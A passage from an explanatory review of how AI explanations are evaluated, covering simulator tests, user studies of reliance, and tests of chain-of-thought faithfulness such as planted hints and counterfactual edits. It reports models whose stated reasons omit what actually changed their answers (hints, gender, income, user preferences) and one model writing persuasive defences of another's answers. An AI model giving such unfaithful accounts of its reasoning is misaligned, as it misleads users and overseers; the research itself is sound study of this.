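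People can take this shortcut too, since they also know what dentists do. Subtracting the score that readers get without an explanation removes the points they earn from their own knowledge. But if a simulator's confidence in its own answer is so high that a useful explanation doesn't change it, subtraction can't show how much the explanation would have helped a more attentive reader. SimEvals largely avoided the problem by training simulators from scratch and inventing the furniture prices.

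### Hiding the names of the classes

To prevent the shortcut, ConSim replaced the class names in some of its tests with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1". The simulator could then no longer answer "surgeon" just because a biography described a surgeon. It had to use the examples and the explanation to predict which label the explained model would give.

Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates a new opportunity for leakage. They added a deliberately empty explanation that names the class as its own concept, so that it explains "surgeon" by "surgeon". With the names visible, this scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation, which is well within chance. With the names hidden, the same explanation revealed to the simulator that "Class 0" meant surgeon. It then scored on average 0.022 higher than the best genuine method they tested and 0.138 higher than no explanation.

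So a method can do well on this test by helping the simulator decode the labels, even if it explains nothing about how the model chose between surgeon and dentist. Removing the class names from the explanation would not prevent this, because a synonym or a phrase like "performs operations" would also reveal the label.

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for such tests:

- Include more of the explained model's errors, since these show what is peculiar to that model.
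- Include an explanation that only leaks the label, and check whether the real ones do better.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report the results of each separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report how large the differences are as well as whether they are statistically significant.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

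The leaking baseline takes the least effort of these and is perhaps the most useful, because it shows how high an empty explanation can score. Adding errors makes the test more sensitive, but the result no longer estimates how well a reader would predict the model in ordinary use, where the model may be right 95% of the time. A lender would therefore want results both with and without the added errors.

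The evidence is limited because the simulators answered without writing out any reasoning first, and had probably seen similar tasks, or even the same texts, in training. Much larger models might make better use of an explanation, but they might also be better at solving the task themselves, which would make them more likely to take the shortcut.

### Comparing people with language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar task to people and to two language models. They started from yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The explained model answered no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and that the game would damage them. The reader then had to predict the model's answer to a changed question, in this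 case whether the Oscars would work if someone altered them to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

The simulators were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4.1. They predicted the answers of three models, with and without those models' self-explanations. Averaged over all conditions, the explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. Twenty-eight student volunteers did the task for one of the three models, GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions in 700.

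Explanations raised the language models' scores seven to fifteen times as much as people's, but these gains aren't directly comparable because the two groups followed different rules. The simulators could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to choose yes or no every time. An explanation could therefore raise a simulator's score just by making it guess more often.

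For GPT-4's explanations, this accounts for most of GPT-4.1's improvement. The figures below are averages over all types of changed question and both types of self-explanation (a chain of thought and a justification written after the answer).

| GPT-4.1 as simulator | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 65% | 82% |
| Accuracy on those it answered | 84% | 87% |
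| Accuracy when "cannot guess" counts as wrong | 55% | 72% |

The second row, a gain of about three points, is closer to the human gain of two. The comparison is inexact because the simulator answered more questions once it had the explanation, and the extra ones may have been harder. The volunteers also worked on a smaller set of questions. Still, the explanations seem to have affected the model and the people similarly. GPT-4.1 answered much more often and was slightly more accurate, while people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale and their accuracy hardly changed.

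The volunteers also wrote down how they reached their predictions, and their accounts help to explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question, but not when the change concerned a condition they hadn't mentioned. Some volunteers who had been right without an explanation switched to a wrong answer because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. An average score hides this misplaced reliance, but user studies can examine it directly.

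The volunteers and GPT-4.1 also benefited most on different kinds of question. Adding background facts to the question produced the volunteers' largest gain, six points, but GPT-4.1's smallest, one or two points. GPT-4.1 was already right about 80% of the time on these questions, so it had less room to improve. The volunteers' gain is based on 100 predictions, so six points means six answers, and the order of the gains might have been different with another group of volunteers.

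The simulators were poor substitutes for people on individual questions. Hong and Roth report that human and model predictions matched about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their detailed results suggest that this figure is for GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 averaged about 57%, both with and without explanations. The more capable model was therefore no better at predicting what people would say on these questions, although Poché and colleagues recommend more capable simulators and there are good reasons to prefer a model that can follow an explanation.

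## What do user studies show that other tests miss?

An explanation can score well on a perturbation test, or help a simulator, without helping a person. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to record both a formal score and people's performance with the same explanations.

### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, made this comparison for six attribution methods that produce saliency maps. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed screening.

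Each participant studied five images along with a classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new images. They did this three times. Most participants also saw a saliency map with each training image, always from the same method. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map could not give the answer away. The researchers then calculated:

usefulness = accuracy after training with maps ÷ accuracy after training without maps

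A score above 1 means the maps helped. A control group saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and did not depend on the classifier.

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second sorted similarly shaped leaves from two plant families. The third often confused red foxes with kit foxes. An asterisk marks scores significantly better than those without maps.

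| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last test on huskies and wolves, participants who had trained with GradCAM predicted 84.1% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. No method helped with the foxes. Plain gradients tied for last on huskies and for first on leaves, so even a user study may not show which method will work best on another task.

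Colin and colleagues also scored each method's faithfulness with a deletion curve, but this score did not predict usefulness. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores.

This result could mean that faithful maps don't help people much, or that deletion is a poor measure of faithfulness, as the experiments with damaged images suggest. The study doesn't establish which is true, and its correlation rests on only twelve points, from six methods on two tasks. It does show that a better deletion score isn't evidence that a method will help anyone.

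For the foxes, Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed which parts of the image the classifier used but not which features it detected there. Highlighting the ears of both species doesn't show which ear shape the classifier associates with red foxes. They also found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

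Other studies of saliency maps are also discouraging. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that the maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports that other kinds of explanation usually did better than saliency maps when researchers compared the two.

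### Predicting the AI or deciding with its help

A loan officer who uses an AI system sees its recommendation on the screen and has to decide whether to follow it, not predict it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from the prediction task carry over to the decision.

Two experiments showed people 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and explanations of it.

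| | Predicting the AI | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Trust with examples (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients (out of 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy with examples when the AI was wrong | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredients when the AI was wrong | 41% | 48% |

People who made the decision preferred the lists of ingredients and trusted them more, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the examples. A designer who asked them which explanation they liked would have chosen the worse one. The prediction task would not have shown the difference in accuracy.

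Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision, but when they judge a meal themselves, they can simply accept the AI's recommendation. Most simulators imitate a person doing the prediction task, so even a perfect imitation could miss differences that appear only when people make the decision.

Explanations did improve the decisions. People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. But the AI was right 75% of the time by itself, so the combination was no better.

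The two experiments differed in more than the task, since people in the first also saw the true fat content of each meal. Still, the researchers repeated both with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

### Agreement with wrong answers

Newer experiments with language models mostly confirm that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI, even when it is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, fixing their analysis plan before collecting data. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious language model that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, which ChatGPT had written for both right and wrong answers.

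Explanations raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high from the start because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Links to sources worked better. When answers came without an explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People also agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%, compared with 83.3% for consistent explanations). But only three explanations contradicted themselves, and something else about those questions might account for the difference.

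Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, gave people a good reason to overrule the AI. In their preregistered experiment, 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Halfway through, they began to receive a score for each candidate's personality fit, which mattered more than any other factor, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. In the second half, participants who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it about 81.5% of the time, whether the reasoning was short or long, compared with 77.3% for those who saw none.

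The new score raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points among those who saw the long version. The researchers conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. Part of the gap may exist because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left them less room to improve. But agreement should not have been higher among people who knew that the AI lacked the most important fact.

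People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches the claims in a language model's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behaviour. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), which studied answers based on retrieved documents, some participants ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic. A simulator given an explanation in its instructions would not show how often people skip it.

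### A false explanation that people liked

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates problems from a competitive engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers they saw were wrong. The participants could follow an argument about physics or mathematics but could rarely solve the problems themselves.

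One group saw R1's chain of thought. Another saw a text by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers had instructed to argue that R1's answer was correct. V3 had not produced the answer, so its text could match how R1 reached it only by coincidence. R1's chain of thought may also be unfaithful, but R1 wrote it while working toward the answer. Asked whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, participants said yes in 83.0% of responses for V3's text and 56.5% for R1's chain of thought.

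Martens and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding, in which people believe they understand a model's logic when they don't. A lender could create the same illusion by having a second model write a sensible reason for every refusal. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people were almost ten times more likely to trust a biased model after seeing misleading explanations than after seeing truthful ones that revealed the bias.

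It is less clear that V3's text led people to worse judgements. For every 50 right and 50 wrong answers, participants accepted roughly these numbers:

| What they saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30 | 27 | 47% |
| V3's defence of the answer | 37 | 29 | 44% |
| R1's chain of thought | 38 | 27 | 42% |
| Arguments for and against | 34 | 23 | 41% |

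Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share in the last column and conclude that one-sided explanations increase it. But by this measure, false trust was highest with no explanation. V3's defence made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and most of the additional ones were right. Showing arguments on both sides gave the best result, but with only 25 people per group, the advantage could be due to chance.

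### Can people tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Only user studies can show whether people understood an explanation, paid attention to it, or trusted it too much. But people are poor judges of whether an explanation accurately describes the model, even when researchers ask them to look for signs of what the model used.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from chains of thought for simple arithmetic problems and checked whether a later sentence changed when the model wrote it again. Eighty people with university degrees tried to pick the one sentence out of four that affected the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

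The "right" answers in this study come from a perturbation test and can be odd. In one example, the earlier sentence that affected "Each sprint is 60 meters" was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the earlier sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the model could still read the length of the sprint in the problem. The study shows that people can't predict how a deletion will change the text. It is less certain whether they also misjudge what mattered to the final answer.

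An older experiment with images had a similar result. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a classifier. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Some of the maps may have been misleading, so the participants were not necessarily at fault, but they had no way to tell which maps to believe.

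### How good is the evidence from user studies?

The result of a user study depends heavily on what the researchers measure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations generally made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it.

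The way researchers observe people can also affect which explanations they prefer. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 more people to think aloud as they judged the meals. Eight preferred the examples, like the people who had predicted the AI's decisions but unlike those who had judged the meals in silence. The researchers suspect that talking made people pay more attention to the explanations.

Many of the samples are too small to detect the differences researchers are looking for. Each group in Palod and colleagues' study judged about 100 wrong answers, so the share they accepted has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points either way. The gap of four or five points between V3's defence and no explanation is well within that margin. Kim and colleagues and Chen, Gao and Liang recruited far more people, so their results deserve more weight.

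Most participants were crowd workers who were paid a few dollars for a task that took between five minutes and an hour, whereas a loan officer may use the same system for years and has to answer for mistakes. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts such as doctors might rely more on their own knowledge than crowd workers do, or might find an AI more persuasive because it uses the jargon of their field.

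Studying people at work is more realistic, but it also misses things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examines real conversations with language models and notes that records of them show what users say next but mostly not what they believe or decide.

Mistakes also have to be common enough to study. Kim et al. and Palod et al. both made the AI wrong half the time, partly because over-reliance is hard to measure when the AI is nearly always right. People might check an AI that is wrong this often more carefully than one that seldom fails. But if a lender's model is wrong in 5% of cases, its loan officers would have to make 2,000 decisions for the lender to see how they handle 100 mistakes.

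## Can a language model's account of its own reasoning be tested?

People can't tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful, so researchers have to compare a model's account of its reasoning with what the model does. This is harder for self-explanations than for feature attributions, because a self-explanation such as "The debt is too high for this income" contains no numbers to compare with a change in the output and doesn't list the factors the model ignored.

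### Describing a decision and causing it

A model that refuses a loan may then write a letter giving its reasons. The letter can't have caused the refusal, because it was written afterwards, but it may describe the cause correctly. A chain of thought is written before the answer and can help cause it. For example, if the model miscalculates the debt ratio in its chain of thought, the mistake may lead to the refusal. The chain of thought may still describe the decision poorly, as when Claude wrote about debt and left out religion.

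Faithfulness concerns how accurately an explanation describes the model's reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test the faithfulness of self-explanations whether or not the text helped to produce the answer. There is some evidence that explanations are more faithful when the answer depends on them, so developers might hope to get faithful accounts by making models reason in writing. Mayne and colleagues think this approach can't last, because more capable models will be able to do more of their reasoning inside the network before writing anything. A model can, for example, add two numbers by one method but describe the method taught in schools.

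### Planting a hint

In the best-known test, which Miles Turpin and others introduced in 2023, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation has left out something that changed the answer. Turpin and others found many such omissions. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others reported that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, often left out hints as well.

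The test works only on a model that follows the hint. Mayne and colleagues call this limitation the vanishing signal problem. They report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the measure two models later, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the system card, the report published with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Later cards may use other tests. A model that ignores every hint will never fail the test, but its explanations of ordinary decisions may be no more faithful than before.

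Hints still change some models' answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, exam questions with hints such as the user's own opinion or a fake answer key. One set of six hints changed its answers to 35% of the questions, and another set changed 16%.

Subtler cues may also sway a model when a professor's opinion does not. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models two-sided questions with cues about which side the user preferred. Some cues stated the preference. Others were emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer it. The cue arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as when an assistant looks up the user's emails.

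Gema and colleagues then took the answers that favoured the user's side and counted how often the chain of thought contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer. They did not count passing mentions of the preference, because a model can mention a preference and then follow it without giving it as a reason. For all 15 models, explicit decisions appeared less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference than when the cue gave it directly.

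This is worrying for anyone who relies on the chain of thought to see what influenced an AI assistant, but the cue may not have influenced every answer that matched it. Depending on the kind of cue, 43–58% of the answers that took a position favoured the user's side. The user preferred each side equally often, so a model that ignored the cue and picked a side would have matched the user's preference about half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding questions on which the model took a firm position without the cue. Still, cues that came through a tool may have had less influence, so the model would have had less to report.

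### Damaging the chain of thought

To find out whether the chain of thought takes part in causing the answer, researchers can damage it and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and others proposed four ways of doing this in 2023:

- *Early answering*: cut the text short and ask for the answer immediately.
- *Adding mistakes*: insert an error and let the model continue from there.
- *Filler text*: replace the whole text with dots.
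- *Paraphrasing*: put the text in other words and let the model continue.

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer counts against the chain of thought because the answer apparently did not depend on it. In the paraphrasing test, a changed answer counts against the chain of thought because the original wording may have carried information a human reader would not see.

Suppose a model writes that the applicant's debt ratio is 48%, that this is too high, and that it will refuse the loan. The tester changes 48% to 28% in the model's text, and the model still refuses. The written figure was not necessary for the refusal, but debt may still have decided the case as the text described, because the model could have taken the real ratio from the application. If the model approves the loan after the change, the text helped cause the decision, but it may still have left out the sentence about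 religion.

As with damaged images, the model may also change its answer because the input is odd, such as a chain of thought that stops mid-sentence.

### Can these tests recognise a faithful explanation?

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) evaluates tests of whether a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the model's answer. The paper uses two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. One version was given the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first version but not the second.

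For each pair of explanations, a good test should give the faithful one a higher score. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which this happens the test's diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher ÷ all pairs

The researchers used two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, and four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. The table shows each test's lowest and highest score across the eight combinations of model and task. A test that scored explanations at random on a fine scale would get about 0.50. The CC-SHAP test uses SHAP to check whether the same input words influenced both the answer and the explanation.

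| Test of the chain of thought | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler text | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.318 | 0.939 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable test, but it beat chance significantly in only five of the eight combinations, and never by much. The filler test seemed to work very well on the fact-checking task with Qwen (0.824), but with Gemma it ranked the unfaithful explanation higher in most pairs on the same task (0.280). No test was significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions.

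Both extreme scores for CC-SHAP come from the analogies, where the right answers are doubtful. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether their changes to the models had worked by comparing the probabilities each version assigned to the two explanations. On the analogies, the models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time. On the other three tasks, CC-SHAP scored between 0.490 and 0.598.

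Two other tests, intended for explanations written after the answer, had diagnosticity close to zero. One inserts a random word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Its diagnosticity was 0.000 in every combination. These tests return only a few possible values, so they often rate both explanations the same, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. When the researchers reduced the filler test to a yes or no, its best diagnosticity fell from 0.824 to 0.008. The scores near zero therefore mean that such tests rarely distinguish the two explanations, not that they prefer the false one.

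The other test that scored near zero, at most 0.077, was a simulatability test in which the simulator had to predict the answer to the same question that the explanation covered. Both explanations start from "no", so either one leads the simulator to the right prediction. To tell them apart, the tester needs a different question, such as whether Berlin is the capital of France. The version that had been told that Berlin is the capital would answer yes, and the other would answer no. The low score is a good reason not to test simulatability on the original question, but it is not evidence against tests that use new questions.

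### Comparing stated reasons with real influences

Another approach is to ask the model for an explanation that makes a definite prediction about its own behaviour. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to make the smallest edit to a text that would reverse their own decision. In one example, Llama 2, a model from Meta, rejected a résumé for a software job. When asked for an edit that would reverse this decision, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. Because the earlier request might have prompted the model to say yes, the researchers submitted the edited résumé in a new conversation, where the model accepted it.

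A refused loan applicant could use the same check, which takes two extra questions and no access to the model's internals. But passing shows only that the whole edit was enough to change the decision. A model that replaced the entire résumé would also pass, without identifying what had mattered. Madsen and colleagues found that success depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2, such edits passed the check only on film reviews. They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general, though the models they tested are now several generations old.

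*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for ordinary explanations, in which the model chooses what to mention. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

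The full method applies this idea to every relevant part of a question:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages and their genders.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The researchers ask the explained model both versions 50 times and measure how far its answers shift. This is the concept's real effect.
4. They count how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence. This is its stated effect.

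The shift in step 3 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, which is zero if the answers don't change. The faithfulness score for a question is then:

faithfulness = correlation between real effects and stated effects, across concepts

A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their influence. A negative score means the explanations tend to cite the less influential concepts.

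One question described two men helping with a bake sale, one rich and one on a low income. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, and the rich man was checking the oven. The models had to say which of them was generally incompetent, or that this was undetermined. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Real effect | How often explanations cited it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
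| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Which man was rich | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the situation as its reason. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's incomes, it often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was just as ambiguous. Mentioning income apparently contributed to its refusal to choose. They suggest that this comes from safety training, which teaches models not to answer potentially harmful questions. An influence left out of an explanation is therefore not always a prejudice, and a single score would not distinguish the two cases.

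On 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. With so few questions, the estimates are too uncertain to rank the models. For example, the range for GPT-3.5 on the first set is 0.42 to 1.00.

The method is most useful for finding what explanations leave out. In one medical case, a young woman had collapsed during sports practice, and her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment more than anything else. Claude's explanations never cited it, but they almost always cited her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect.

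The score also doesn't detect some errors, because it records whether an explanation cites a concept but not whether the explanation says the concept counted for or against the decision. If Claude had written that the patient's refusal of treatment counted in favour of hospital care when it had counted against it, the score would be the same. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, as the debt ratio and the monthly payments are in a loan application.

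### Predicting the next decision

The test by Mayne and colleagues does not depend on planted hints or on a list of concepts. It relies on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. It has four steps:

1. The explained model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset.
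3. A simulator predicts the explained model's answer to the second case, knowing its answer to the first. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer that the explained model actually gives.

The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest possible improvement:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

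If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 0.30. The explanations closed 30% of the gap between the simulator's original accuracy and perfect prediction. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 would give only 0.12, because there was more room to improve. A score of 0 means the explanations made no difference on balance, and a negative score means they misled the simulator. The score becomes unstable when accuracy without explanations is very high. If that accuracy is 0.95, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.20 to the score.

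The second case should not differ too much from the first, or the simulator will need facts that the explanation could not be expected to contain. A case written by another model may also be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues tried Matton and colleagues' method on breast cancer records, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details, so they instead used real records that differed from the first in at most two features.

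The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Most questions required a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. One dataset contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results of five simulators.

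Explanations helped the simulators predict all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0–36.5%). The smallest models gave the least informative explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. NSG varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% across all models for diabetes and 6.0% for the car dilemmas.

The paper also calls an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading it. Among the models listed, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1% (the smallest Qwen 3 model). Some may be due to chance, since each explained model answered every question only once and might have answered differently on another try.

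In one example, researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which four men would die if the car continued straight ahead and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to continue. Its explanation was that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. A reader of the explanation would expect the car to continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same, and the explanations never mentioned gender.

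Such cases were not typical of the mistakes. In predicting people's incomes, explanations were misleading more often when the second case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing their main criteria and were not concealing social bias.

### Where does the gain come from?

An explanation could help a simulator predict a model's answers without containing any knowledge specific to that model. For example, an explanation that high glucose suggests diabetes would help to predict almost any competent model. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

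| Explained models | NSG with their own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is statistically solid, and it can't come only from a hidden chain of thought, because the Gemma 3 models don't write one. But it is small, since an outsider that had seen only the question and the answer provided 88–95% of the gain.

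The explanations could still be true, since models trained on similar data may decide in similar ways, and one model's explanation would then also be true of another. However, a high NSG does not show that a model has reported on its own workings, because the model may only have given the usual reasons for the answer.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar result for reading comprehension. They gave a simulator one model's answer to a question about a passage and asked it to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The model's chain of thought raised the simulator's accuracy by 18–24 points, while an explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3–4. But Llama 3's chain of thought, which added 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama 3's own answers, still added 18.2 on average when it predicted other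 models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage or about how models in general read it.

A more serious problem is that a chain of thought can make it harder to predict when a model will change its answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, repeated the NSG test on three small reasoning models, using the chain of thought as the explanation. The overall scores were good, between 29.8% and 38.4%. But when the model's second answer differed from its first, the chain of thought lowered the simulators' accuracy by two or three points.

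In one pair, two patients differed only in their genetic risk of diabetes. The model answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. In its chain of thought for the first patient, it had written that genetic risk mattered less and that glucose was the main factor, so all three simulators wrongly predicted "no" for the second patient too.

The overall gain must therefore have come from cases in which the answer stayed the same, where explanations may have stopped the simulators from predicting changes that did not happen. These cases are less useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, who wants to know which differences between applicants change the decision. In cases where the answer did change, the explanations of these three models did slightly more harm than good. Whether the same is true of larger models is an open question.

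NSG also depends on how consistent the explained model is. If a model's answer to the same question varies, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest score possible with perfect knowledge of a model's usual answers. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, which scored 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore accounted for less than half of the gap between each model's score and 100%.

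When developers change a model, a drop in its NSG does not by itself show whether the model's explanations or its behaviour got worse. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a small open model, to reason more briefly. The original model decided diabetes cases almost entirely by glucose, and its chain of thought named glucose as the reason. After training, the chain of thought still named glucose, but the model gave its most common answer only 83.5% of the time, down from 99.4%, and its NSG on these cases fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The lower score is fair, because glucose had become a less accurate explanation of the model's answers.

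The main NSG results apply to short records and yes-or-no answers, and the researchers have not extended the measure to free text. The measure is also an average, so a particular loan applicant can't use it to decide whether to believe the letter. The models also had no clear incentive to mislead anyone. A model with such an incentive could give explanations that predict its behaviour well in ordinary cases but fail in the few that matter.

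### Training models to explain themselves better

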